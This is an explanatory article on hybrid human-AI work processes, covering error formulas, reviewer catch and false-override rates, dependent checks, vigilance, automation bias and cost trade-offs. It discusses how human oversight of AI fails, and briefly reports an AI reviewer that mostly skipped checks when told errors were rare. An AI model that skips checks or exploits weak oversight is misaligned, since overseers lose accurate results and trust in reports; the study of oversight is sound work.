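# Hybrid human-AI work processes and overall accuracy standards

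## What a hybrid process is and what standard it must meet

In a hybrid process, an AI does some steps of a task, people do the others, and someone judges the final result. Organisations build such processes when an AI gets most of a task right but not enough to work alone. They add human review, automatic checks and limits on what the AI may do, hoping that the whole process will meet an accuracy standard that the AI alone would miss. Researchers have studied examples in contract review, invoice handling, clinical audit and data collection from medical studies.

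### A clerk and a thousand contracts

Suppose that a company wants the total value of each of its 1,000 contracts in a database. An AI reads the contracts and fills in the figures, and a clerk compares every figure with the contract and corrects what looks wrong. Before the clerk starts, 900 figures are right, so the AI accuracy (a) is 0.90. The clerk finds and corrects 70 of the AI's 100 errors, which is a catch rate (d) of 0.70. The clerk also misreads a few contracts and turns 9 of the 900 correct figures into errors, a false override rate (f) of 0.01. The database now holds 30 errors that the clerk missed and 9 that the clerk made. The final error rate, meaning the share of results that are wrong after every check and correction, is therefore 3.9%. (The next section gives the general formula.)

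All of these numbers depend on a reference answer, which evaluators treat as correct. In *A Few Good Clauses*, Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on 26 kinds of contract information, including dates and contract values. At least two lawyers reviewed each of the 24 test contracts, and a senior lawyer settled their disagreements. Five general-purpose models scored between 0.78 and 0.82 on F1, which combines the share of extracted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the model found. The researchers work for a company whose own model scored 0.84. The scores also depend on the scoring rule, which counted an answer about money or dates if it contained the lawyers' text or if the passage it cited overlapped with theirs. Read literally, that rule gives credit for a wrong amount if the model cited the right clause.

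The clerk's errors and the AI's errors may also fall on the same contracts. If an amendment on page 60 raises the price and the AI overlooks it, a clerk who checks the figure against page 4 will overlook it too. This tendency of two parts of a process to fail on the same items is called dependence. *The American Medical Directory Panel* (2026) describes two AI workflows that transcribed a 1921 directory. One recovered 97.45% of the entries in a manual transcription and the other 94.13%. If they had failed independently, a table of every entry that either one found would have missed about 0.15% of the entries. The actual combined table missed 1.72%, more than ten times as many. Both workflows started from the same machine-read text of the page images, which probably explains part of the overlap. The manual transcription was the reference answer, and its own accuracy remains an open question.

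Sometimes the clerk accepts an error even with the correct figure in view. For example, the page shows 84,000, the AI enters 48,000, and the clerk accepts 48,000. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

Checking all 1,000 figures takes time, so the company may decide to check only some. To choose which, it needs a confidence signal, a score for each figure that is meant to show how likely the figure is to be right. The company picks a cut-off, and figures that score above it go straight into the database. This is called release, which means that an AI output takes effect without human review. Figures below the cut-off go to the clerk, which is called escalation. If 600 of the 1,000 figures score above the cut-off, the automation rate is 60%.

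A program can do some of the checking too. If a contract lists instalments, the program can add them up and accept the AI's total only if it matches exactly. This checker is sound for the addition, meaning that it never accepts a wrong total, though it may reject a correct one, such as a total the AI wrote out in words. It doesn't catch errors the AI made in reading the instalments.

### The basic arrangements

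The clerk who checks every figure is what Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a gate, meaning that the process produces no result without the clerk's contribution. The law-firm system described in *From Data Room to Report* (Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues, 2026) works roughly this way. An AI extracts information from a target company's documents, and lawyers review the findings before they go into the report.

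In other processes, a person reviews only some outputs. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes an invoice workflow that messages a person and waits for a decision when a case is ambiguous. Whether a person reviews an output can also depend on the type of information. *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a study of data extraction from ultrasound reports, found that the AI was right on 97.3% of dates but only 77.3% of fields that required choosing a category. It therefore recommends automatic checks for the dates and mandatory human review for the categories.

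A person may instead watch the AI act. Baum and Laux call this person a switch, because the AI's actions take effect unless the person steps in. The person can stop an action only by watching live, since reading the logs each Friday would only let them change later ones.

A second system can take over the checking. In the workflows that Cho and Sun (2026) study in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, one AI component proposes an answer and another scores it. If the score is low, the system tries again, or passes the task to a human expert once the attempts run out. A wrong answer may still score high, such as one about a financial report that uses the wrong year.

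Finally, an organisation can change the conditions under which the AI works so that fewer errors can occur or more of them are visible. It can restrict the AI to standard contracts, cap the payments the AI may approve, or have the AI attach a source passage and page number to every finding, as Hübers and colleagues' system does. Most working processes combine several of these arrangements.

### What counts as accurate enough

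The simplest standard is a fixed maximum error rate. Cho and Sun use a limit of 5%, but they apply it only to released answers. The final error rate can still exceed 5%, because the limit excludes mistakes by the experts who handle escalated cases. An organisation that wants to limit the error rate of the whole process has to measure those mistakes too.

Another standard requires the new process to be no worse than the present human one. In a trial, the company would fix a margin in advance, say one percentage point, and the hybrid process would pass if the data ruled out a larger shortfall. Statisticians call this result non-inferiority. How strict the standard is depends on how well the humans in the comparison perform. The British government's consultation on self-driving cars, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes the "careful and competent" driver as the benchmark. It treats the average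 driver as a lower standard because the average includes distracted and drunk drivers.

Many tasks need separate limits on missed cases and false alarms. Experts at a 2014 World Health Organization (WHO) meeting set targets for tests used to decide who needs full tuberculosis testing. According to *Study Guidance for TB Triage Tests* (2019), such a test should ideally flag 95% of people who have the disease (its sensitivity) and clear 80% of those who do not (its specificity). WHO (2025) announced updated targets for screening tests, which apply to any technology, including software that reads chest X-rays.

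A standard can also weight errors by harm. Canada used to require that live television captions match the spoken words 95% of the time. Broadcasters replied that nobody could achieve this, and *Fit for What Purpose?* (Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen, 2025) reports that only 19% of 265 monitored programmes did, all of them with human captioners. The country's broadcasting regulator, the CRTC (2019), then switched to requiring a score of 98 on a scale called NER. This scale deducts a full point for an error that misleads viewers, half a point for a confusing one and a quarter for a harmless one. The score is the word count minus these deductions, expressed as a percentage of the word count. British human captions had averaged 98.4% on it. The two samples differ, so the figures suggest but do not prove that the same captions would fail the old test and pass the new one. Weighting requires someone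 to judge how serious each error is. Evaluators with three hours of training gave inconsistent scores, and the CRTC now requires certified evaluators. It also refused to set a lower mark of 97 for small stations, some of which use voice recognition, so the same standard applies however a station makes its captions.

Whether a hybrid process is judged better than people working alone can depend on the standard used. Suppose a company asks which of its 1,000 contracts contain a penalty clause, and 50 do. The hybrid process misses 20 of the 50 and raises 10 false alarms. The clerks, working alone, missed 2 and raised 38 false alarms, because they flagged anything doubtful. The hybrid process therefore makes fewer errors overall, 30 compared with 40, but misses more of the contracts the company is looking for.

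| Standard | Hybrid process | Clerks alone |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5% of answers wrong | 3.0%: passes | 4.0%: passes |
| No more errors than the clerks make | 30 against 40: passes | (the benchmark) |
| At least 95% of penalty clauses found and 80% of other contracts cleared | 60% and 98.9%: fails | 96% and 96%: passes |
| At most 100 harm points, with 10 for a missed clause and 1 for a false alarm | 210: fails | 58: passes |

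The hybrid process makes a quarter fewer errors than the clerks but does more than three times the harm if a missed clause counts as much as 10 false alarms. It does more harm than the clerks whenever a missed clause counts for more than about 1.6 false alarms.

### Why the AI's own accuracy does not settle the matter

An AI that falls short of a standard can still be part of a process that meets it, if the process finds enough of the errors. The amount of human work this takes can differ widely between similarly accurate systems. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury after a scan. Two of the systems were right on 72.8% and 72.5% of the cases. For the whole process to meet a 76% target under a statistical test that allowed for chance, the more accurate system would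 have had to send 39.2% of its cases to a clinician, and the other only 29.6%. Each system's stated confidence determined which cases were sent, so the amount of review depended on how well that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers assumed that hypothetical clinicians would resolve 90% of the cases they received.

*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) reports an even wider spread with a single model, GPT-4o, which sorted 1,200 British parliamentary questions by topic under eight different set-ups. Accuracy stayed between 68.2% and 70.3%, but the same cut-off on the confidence score would have sent between 0.9% and 41.0% of the answers to a person. Part of this spread may come from how Yorke extracted the score, which in some set-ups could be read before the model reached its final answer. An organisation that copied a cut-off from one set-up to another would still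 get a very different process.

High accuracy before the check does not guarantee that the whole process will meet its standard. The few remaining errors may be the harmful kind, as with the missed penalty clauses, or a careless check may add new ones.

### Why the human process is the fair comparison

Comparing a hybrid process with perfection hides the mistakes people make in the same work. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of extracting data from medical studies within six ongoing evidence reviews. In one, an AI extracted the data and a person verified them; in the other, people did everything. Across 9,341 data items, the AI-assisted process got 9.0% wrong and the human process 11.0%. Major errors were about equally common, at 2.5% and 2.7% respectively. A 5% limit on errors would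 have ruled out both processes, and an organisation that applied it only to the AI-assisted one would have kept the human process, which made more errors.

Matching the present process is not good enough if that process is unacceptable. The comparison can also mislead, because reference answers usually come from people and some apparent AI errors may be human errors. In Yorke's experiment, all eight set-ups agreed with one another but disagreed with the human label on 191 questions. We can't tell from that count alone whether the AI set-ups shared an error or the human coder made a mistake.

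Researchers often use a different test, complementarity, which requires a person with an AI to do better than either would alone. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) objects that this test is purely relative. An unskilled person and a poor AI can pass it and still be wrong most of the time. The test can also rule out a process that is good enough. If the standard is 96% accuracy, the clerks alone reach 98% and the hybrid process reaches 97% in half the time, many organisations would reasonably choose the hybrid.

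### Three answers

People disagree about whether a process built around an imperfect AI can be trusted, and their answers fall into three groups.

On the optimistic view, partial accuracy is enough if the whole process is reliable. Chatrath and colleagues argue that an AI that is right on 80% of cases may or may not be ready for use, depending on whether the process can identify the wrong 20% and send them to a person, and on how much the extra review costs.

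Critics of human review answer that it gives false comfort because reviewers miss errors. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) says that a person who must approve every output "supplies no oversight at all" when approval becomes routine. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such arrangements "fictional human oversight". *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) adds a reason why competent people fail. It cites AI-written clinical summaries with invented content in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. These rates are too low for a reader to notice item by item, but the errors add up over thousands of summaries. Reviewers may also not know that they are failing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised an AI that wrote software. They felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks that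 could not have exposed those defects.

The third answer is that, as AI improves, the human check starts to make the results less accurate. Suppose the clerk from the first example, as skilled as before, checks an AI that is right 99.5% of the time, which means it makes 5 errors in 1,000 figures. The clerk corrects three or four of them but introduces errors into about ten correct figures, so the database ends up with about 11 errors instead of 5. Similarly, if reviewers have the 90% success rate that Chatrath and colleagues assumed, their review makes the results worse when the AI is right on 95% of the cases they receive. The argument is strongest where reviewers keep changing correct answers at the old rate. A clerk who learned to leave a better AI's figures alone would do less damage, but might also catch fewer errors.

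## How the errors of the parts combine

When a person reviews every output, a wrong result can reach the end in two ways. Either the AI made an error and the reviewer missed it, or the AI was right and the reviewer changed the answer to a wrong one. The AI gets a share 1 − a of the items wrong, and the reviewer misses a share 1 − d of those. The AI gets a share a right, and the reviewer spoils a share f of those. The two groups don't overlap, so they add up:

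final error rate = (1 − a)(1 − d) + a·f

If the clerk with the 1,000 contracts catches 80% of the AI's 100 errors instead of 70%, 20 remain. The clerk still adds 9 new errors, so 29 figures are wrong, a final error rate of 2.9%.

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same sum for AI models that revise an existing answer, and points out that it is bookkeeping rather than a theory. The sum is exact for any batch in which someone has compared every item with the reference answer before and after the check. It becomes a forecast only when an organisation applies the rates to new work, and the rates can change. In one of Reitich's tests, a model revising 357 working computer programs broke 28 of them, but it broke 100 when it also received material that another model had written.

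The catch rate counts only errors that the reviewer corrects, so noticing a wrong answer and replacing it with another wrong answer does not count. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) describes an AI corrector that replaced one wrong drug name with another.

An organisation that starts from a standard can solve the formula for the catch rate it needs. To keep the final error rate at or below a limit E, the clerk must catch at least 1 − (E − a·f)/(1 − a) of the AI's errors. If the AI is 90% accurate and the clerk wrongly overrides 1% of its correct answers, a 5% limit requires the clerk to catch 59% of the AI's errors, and a 2% limit requires 89%. A 0.5% limit cannot be met, because the clerk's false overrides alone produce an error rate of 0.9%.

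### When review makes results worse

Review lowers the error rate only if it corrects more items than it spoils, so (1 − a)d must exceed a·f. Review therefore breaks even at a catch rate of f·a/(1 − a). The table shows this break-even rate for a reviewer who spoils 1% of correct answers, and the last column shows the result if that reviewer catches 80% of errors.

| AI accuracy | Errors before review | Catch rate needed to break even | Errors after review |
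|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 4% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 2.9% |
| 95% | 5% | 19% | 1.95% |
| 99% | 1% | 99% | 1.19% |
| 99.5% | 0.5% | impossible | 1.10% |

When the AI is 90% accurate, almost any attentive reviewer improves the results. When it is 99% accurate, the clerk introduces about as many errors as the AI made, and would have to catch nearly all of the AI's errors just to break even. Reitich frames this as a limit on false overrides. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a checker that changes more than one in 19 correct answers to wrong ones makes the results worse, even if it catches every error.

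Reitich also reworks results from a 2024 paper by Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 school mathematics problems. It had 191 right before the review and 183 after. The review must therefore have spoiled at least 8 correct answers, and could have spoiled as many as 17 if it also fixed all 9 wrong ones. The published totals do not show the actual number. An organisation that records only accuracy before and after a check will have the same trouble telling whether a reviewer changes too many correct answers or finds too few errors.

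As models improve, reviewers must spoil a smaller share of correct answers to remain useful. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors improves overall accuracy only if they spoil less than 8.9% of correct answers when the AI is 90% accurate, 0.8% when it is 99% accurate and 0.08% when it is 99.9% accurate. The catch rate may also fall as models improve, because the easy errors disappear first. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one did. Those were older models checking themselves, so the result is only weak evidence about human reviewers, whose measured catch rates vary widely.

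False overrides seem to depend a good deal on what the checker can see. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors*, AI models that corrected speech transcripts without the recording changed between 12.8% and 31.9% of the error-free drafts. With the recording, they changed between 1.0% and 2.6%. There were few error-free drafts, and some of the changes affected only spelling, but the gap is large. Similarly, in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), models that reviewed their own work turned right answers into wrong ones at a rate of at most 2.1% on problems whose solutions are easy to verify, and up to 13.25% on harder-to-verify ones. Letting the clerk override a figure only after finding the correct one in the contract would probably improve a good AI's results more than telling the clerk to be more suspicious.

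The break-even rule applies only to the items a person reviews. Suppose the AI gets 99% of the 1,000 figures right, and a confidence signal picks out 100 figures that contain 8 of the 10 errors. The AI's accuracy on those 100 is 92%, so the clerk needs to catch only a little over 11.5% of the errors in them to fix more than they introduce. The rule also counts all errors equally. If an error the AI makes does ten times as much damage as one the clerk introduces, the required catch rates in the table fall to a tenth of their values, and even the 99.5% accurate AI's work is worth reviewing.

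### Two checks that fail together

A company that finds 2.9% too high may add a second clerk. If each clerk misses 20% of the AI's errors, the share that gets past both is 4% (20% × 20%) only if the clerks' misses are independent.

Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, call it "most unusual" for one person's error and a second person's failure to catch it to be independent. They define five levels of dependence, each with a formula that converts the second check's ordinary failure rate, N, into its failure rate on items where the first check has already failed.

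| Dependence | Second check's failure rate after a first failure | With N = 20% | AI errors that pass both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | N | 20% | 4% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 24% | 4.8% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 31% | 6.3% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 60% | 12% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 20% |

The three middle formulas move the failure rate a twentieth, a seventh, or half of the way from N to certainty. In a matching example from the handbook, a task that ordinarily fails 0.3% of the time fails 5.3% of the time when it follows a failed task at low dependence. Under high dependence, the second clerk finds only 8 of the 20 errors that the first one left, although the same clerk working alone would find 80 of the original 100.

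Swain and Guttmann expect more dependence between tasks that are close together in time and place, and between people with similar training, status and responsibilities. They illustrate the levels of dependence with a man checking his own tax return. If he adds up a column again in the same direction, dependence is high. If he adds it from the bottom up, dependence is low, though not zero, because he may mistake the same 3 for an 8 both times. If he waits a day and starts over, his arithmetic errors are practically independent. But he will probably misread an ambiguous instruction the same way again, even after waiting.

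A shared source of error can make several checks fail at once. In another example from Swain and Guttmann, a technician calibrates three instruments with the same test equipment. If the technician had a 1% chance of getting each instrument wrong independently, all three would be wrong one time in a million. But if the equipment is set up wrongly, every instrument looks as though it needs adjusting, and Swain and Guttmann put the chance of three undetected miscalibrations at one in a thousand. Similarly, two clerks who work from the same faulty scan of a contract can make the same error.

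The formulas are rough. Swain and Guttmann chose the fractions because they gave believable answers, after discarding an earlier set of roughly a quarter, a half and three quarters, and they called the values interim. Yang and Park (2026) write in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that analysts have nevertheless used them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park estimated dependence from the errors of students who ran a simulated reactor start-up. For eight pairs of actions, the failure rate of the second action was between 20% and 100% of the way to certainty, so every pair exceeded the handbook's moderate level. Each estimate rests on only one or two double failures in 12 to 16 trials, and the estimates exclude pairs with no double failures. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has since developed a model based on how the first failure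 changes the situation in which the second person acts.

The two AI transcriptions of the 1921 medical directory fit the pattern. When the first workflow misses something, the chance that the second also misses it rises between 27% and 65% of the way to certainty, depending on which workflow counts as the first. Researchers have also measured how often different AI models make the same mistakes, and the overlap is usually well above chance.

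The formulas apply to a second check. The first clerk's catch rate already includes any dependence between the clerk and the AI, provided it was measured on real AI errors. Some organisations plant errors in the work and count how many the reviewer finds. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, warns that this can make detection look better than it is. A planted error may be an obviously misplaced digit, while the AI's real errors are often plausible readings of a confusing clause.

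More checks also mean more false overrides. If each new clerk independently catches 80% of the remaining errors and spoils 1% of correct figures, the final error rate falls from 2.9% after one clerk to 1.6% after two and 1.3% after three, but never drops below 1.2%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) describes the same kind of limit for models that repeatedly revise their answers. The limit disappears only if the checks never change a correct answer. The error rate would then be 2% after one clerk, 0.4% after two and 0.08% after three.

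### What process safety allows for a human check

Chemical plants also rely on people as a safeguard, and their engineers have rules for how much a human check may count. In a layers of protection analysis, they list the safeguards that could keep a fault from causing an accident, such as relief valves, automatic shutdowns and an operator who responds to an alarm, and assign each layer a probability of failing when needed. According to the consultancy Process Improvement Institute (2010), a layer counts only if it is independent of the original fault and the other layers, can stop the accident, is kept in working order and has evidence for its failure rate. Some companies give human responses no credit, partly because human error is hard to measure at a particular site.

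Others do give credit. Process Improvement Institute (2026) notes that both of the industry's main guidebooks on the method allow it under certain conditions. The consultancy recommends testing the operators and retraining them regularly to confirm that they succeed often enough. According to an article on alarms from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), engineers usually assume that the operator responds correctly 90% of the time, if the action is simple and well documented and the signals are clear and reliable. A badly designed alarm system can bring the failure rate close to 50%, and the response then no longer counts as a layer. False alarms are one cause, because operators stop relying on the system when a quarter of alarms are false.

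A clerk who reviews AI output would often fail the test of independence, like the one who overlooked the amendment on page 60. The 90% figure would also be generous for the clerk, who has to find errors without the alarm that alerts an operator. An organisation that has not measured its own catch rate has little reason to assume 90% for routine review.

### Errors in chains of steps

Many tasks consist of several steps, and an error in any of them can make the result wrong. To report a contract's current value, the AI may have to find the right contract, collect the amendments, read the prices and convert the currency. Swain and Guttmann's rule for independent steps is to multiply their success rates. By this rule, if each step is right 99% of the time, a ten-step task succeeds 90.4% of the time (0.99¹⁰), a twenty-step task 82% and a hundred-step task 37%. The rule underestimates accuracy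 where a later step exposes or repairs an earlier error.

Dependence weakens repeated checks, but it helps here because when errors tend to occur in the same runs, more runs are error-free. In one of Swain and Guttmann's examples, three tasks have error rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. The chance of at least one error is about 6% at low dependence and 3.6% at high dependence.

A company can review the finished result or check each step along the way. The final error rates below assume ten steps that are each 99% accurate and a reviewer who catches 80% of errors in either case.

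| Arrangement | Reviewer spoils 1% | Reviewer spoils 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| One check at the end | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| A check after every step | 11.3% | 3.0% |

If a reviewer wrongly overrides 1% of correct work, checking every step is worse than not checking at all. Each step is already 99% accurate, so the reviewer would have to catch 99% of its errors just to offset the new ones they introduce, and they can introduce errors at all ten steps. The same reviewer improves accuracy a lot by checking only the final result, which is just 90% accurate without review.

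But checks after each step and a single check at the end are rarely equally good. Comparing one exchange rate with a published table is easy, while detecting that a final total is wrong because the AI overlooked an amendment nine steps earlier may be nearly impossible. If the check after each step catches 95% of errors and the check at the end only 50%, with false overrides at 0.1% for both, the stepwise checks leave 1.5% of results wrong and the final check 4.9%. Early checks also save rework, since an error in the second step that is found only at the end may force the company to repeat nine steps. Stepwise checks therefore suit steps that someone can verify quickly against a source, especially early steps that much else depends on. For routine checks, a program that never rejects correct work is better suited than a person.

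### Whether the process costs less than doing the work by hand

A hybrid process can meet its accuracy standard and still not be worth running. Its cost per item is the price of the AI plus the cost of the time spent reviewing its work and redoing whatever the reviewer rejects. The most widely cited estimate comes from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations and had other experts compare AI and human work blind on 220 of them. Doing a task by hand took 404 minutes on average and cost $361 in wages, while judging an AI draft took 109 minutes and cost $86.

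The researchers then considered an expert who requests one draft, reviews it and does the whole task by hand if the draft is not good enough. They counted a draft as good enough if the graders had preferred it to the human version, which happened 39% of the time for GPT-5. The expected time is 360 minutes, made up of about 4.5 minutes for the AI, 109 for the review and 61% of the 404 minutes the task takes by hand. That makes the process 1.12 times as fast as working by hand and lowers the cost by a factor of 1.18. If the expert keeps requesting new drafts until one is good enough, these figures rise to 1.39 and 1.63. GPT-5 on its own was 90 times as fast as the experts. With the older GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of the comparisons, the single-draft process was slower than working by hand. Given the times above, the single-draft process saves time only if more than about 28% of drafts are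 good enough.

The estimate is too strict because it counts every draft that lost or tied as useless, although experts who looked again at GPT-5's losing drafts most often rated them acceptable but weaker than the human version. It is also too lenient because it assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad draft. About 3% of the ratings of losing drafts were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and the estimate leaves out the damage such a draft does if the reviewer misses it.

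Lijo replaces the assumption of a full redo with a range. GPT-5's speed-up is 1.12 if every rejected draft needs a complete redo, and 3.56 (404 divided by 113.5) if repairs take no time. Models have improved greatly since GPT-5, but this upper limit hardly depends on the model. If a person spends 109 minutes reviewing each draft, even a perfect, instantaneous AI would make the process only 3.7 times as fast. Newer measurements also suggest that the human part takes most of the time. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), experts with AI help took 23% less time than experts without it, though the margin of error includes no saving. An AI system working alone took 87% less time than the unaided experts.

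Whether a hybrid process is worth using depends on both the time it saves and the errors it adds. Suppose entering a contract value by hand takes 6 minutes and leaves 2% of the figures wrong. Checking the AI's figure takes 2 minutes, and the clerk re-enters 89 figures by hand (the 80 caught errors and the 9 false overrides). For 1,000 contracts, the hybrid process then takes about 42 hours instead of 100, but leaves 29 errors instead of 20. That saves 3,466 minutes, or about 385 minutes per extra error. The company gains if a wrong figure creates less than about six and a half hours of work later on.

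Lijo calls this figure the break-even defect cost and calculates it for an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave business consultants a task they had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants with GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes instead of 37.7, but only 60% of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those without AI. Using GPT-4 saved time overall only if someone could find and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes.

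The same reasoning shows when to stop checking. In one of Lijo's examples, an error takes 5 minutes on average to find, 10 minutes to repair and 600 minutes to deal with if it gets through. Checking is worthwhile only while the AI gets more than about 0.85% of its drafts wrong. To show with 95% confidence that the AI's error rate has fallen to that level, the company would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

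Guessing the AI's error rate instead can create more work than it saves. Lijo had an AI reviewer check financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. The reviewer caught every wrong figure when told the true rate, but when told the rate was 3%, it mostly skipped the checks, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Using the times Lijo had assigned, skipping checks saved 21 minutes per brief and caused 135 minutes of later work. Lijo's threshold for giving up review also leaves out false overrides. If a reviewer sometimes spoils correct drafts, review stops being worthwhile at a higher AI error rate than the threshold.

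## What human reviewers and monitors catch and miss

The clerk's catch rates of 70% and 80% were assumptions. In experiments, people have caught anywhere from about 20% to more than 90% of errors or hidden targets, depending on the task, how rare the targets were and whether a machine had already suggested an answer. To correct an error, a reviewer must look in the right place, recognise that something is wrong and trust that judgement over the AI's answer. Reviewers fail at each step for different reasons.

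### Attention falls over time

During the Second World War, British airmen watching radar screens on long patrols missed more German submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and report each time it made a double jump. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes a steep drop in detections over the first 30 minutes and a slower decline after that. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, puts the initial drop at about 10%. In many later experiments, the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15 minutes.

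Psychologists still disagree about why people detect fewer signals the longer they keep watch. They may get worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may only grow more reluctant to report a doubtful one. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review 75 years of this dispute in *The vigilance decrement*. False reports often fall along with detections, which suggests reluctance, but someone who stopped looking for a while would produce much the same pattern.

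The difference matters for a hybrid process because a reluctant reviewer also wrongly changes fewer correct answers. Suppose the clerk is checking a 99% accurate AI, and over an afternoon the catch rate falls from 80% to 50% while the false override rate falls from 1% to 0.3%. The final error rate then falls from 1.2% to 0.8%. If the clerk instead gets worse at telling right figures from wrong ones, the catch rate falls without a drop in false overrides to offset it.

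The decline in detection over time probably matters less in document review than in live monitoring. Mackworth's observers had to notice a signal that lasted only a moment, whereas a wrong contract value stays on the page, so the clerk can take a break and look again.

### Rare errors get through more often

Rarity is probably the bigger problem for the clerk. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed that people searching images for a target do much worse when targets are rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

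Experts also miss more cases when cases are rare. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes an experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of cancers under clinic conditions, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

Reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which offsets part of the benefit of a better AI. If Wolfe and colleagues' miss rates applied to an AI whose error rate fell from 50% to 1%, the errors that got past the reviewer would fall from 3.5% of all items to 0.3%. A fiftyfold drop in the AI's errors would therefore produce only about a twelvefold drop in the errors that the reviewer misses.

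People also adjust to how often each kind of target appears, and they tend to miss the rare ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A clerk who corrects misplaced decimal points every day may therefore become very good at finding them but still overlook a clause the AI invented in one contract out of a thousand.

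Several things seem to cause these misses. People who rarely find anything get into the habit of answering "nothing here" and answer too quickly. Their minds also wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*) compared searches with targets in 10% and 50% of displays and concluded that mind wandering was the main cause of missing rare targets. Reviewers may also save effort deliberately. In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident.

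### Fluent answers and suggested answers

People who work in a hurry often leave typing errors and half-finished sentences, which help reviewers see where to check more closely. But a language model writes just as cleanly when a figure is wrong as when it is right. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research showing that people tend to judge text as true when it is easy to read. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluency makes reviewers miss more AI errors, but found no study that tested this directly.

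Much better evidence shows that people tend towards an answer suggested to them. The same review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
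|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions, either by following the suggestion or by making some other mistake. The researchers invented the suggestions and made 12 of the 40 wrong, a much higher error rate than a hospital would accept in a system it bought. The figures therefore show how strongly advice can influence a specialist, but are much less useful for estimating how many errors would get through in a clinic.

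Language models have a similar effect on doctors who know about the models' faults. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, all 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to spot their errors. Each then worked through six cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions. That group's diagnostic accuracy was about 73%, compared with 85% for the group with error-free suggestions. If the errors lowered accuracy only on the three cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases fell by about 23 percentage points.

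### Physicians and a failing AI

In both of those experiments, the AI was as unreliable at the end as after the first few cases. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice when an AI gets worse during use. The 48 participants, described in the paper as physicians although 18 were final-year medical students, classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation, but its suggestions were right 90% of the time in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and never in the fourth. In the fourth block, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

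The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Even in the first block, they were less accurate than the AI would have been alone. By the formula for the final error rate, they must have answered wrongly on at least 9.5% of the recordings that the AI had classified correctly in that block, and on more if they caught any of its errors. In the last block, every AI suggestion was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants who rejected a suggestion gave the right answer. Their catch rate was therefore also 58%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

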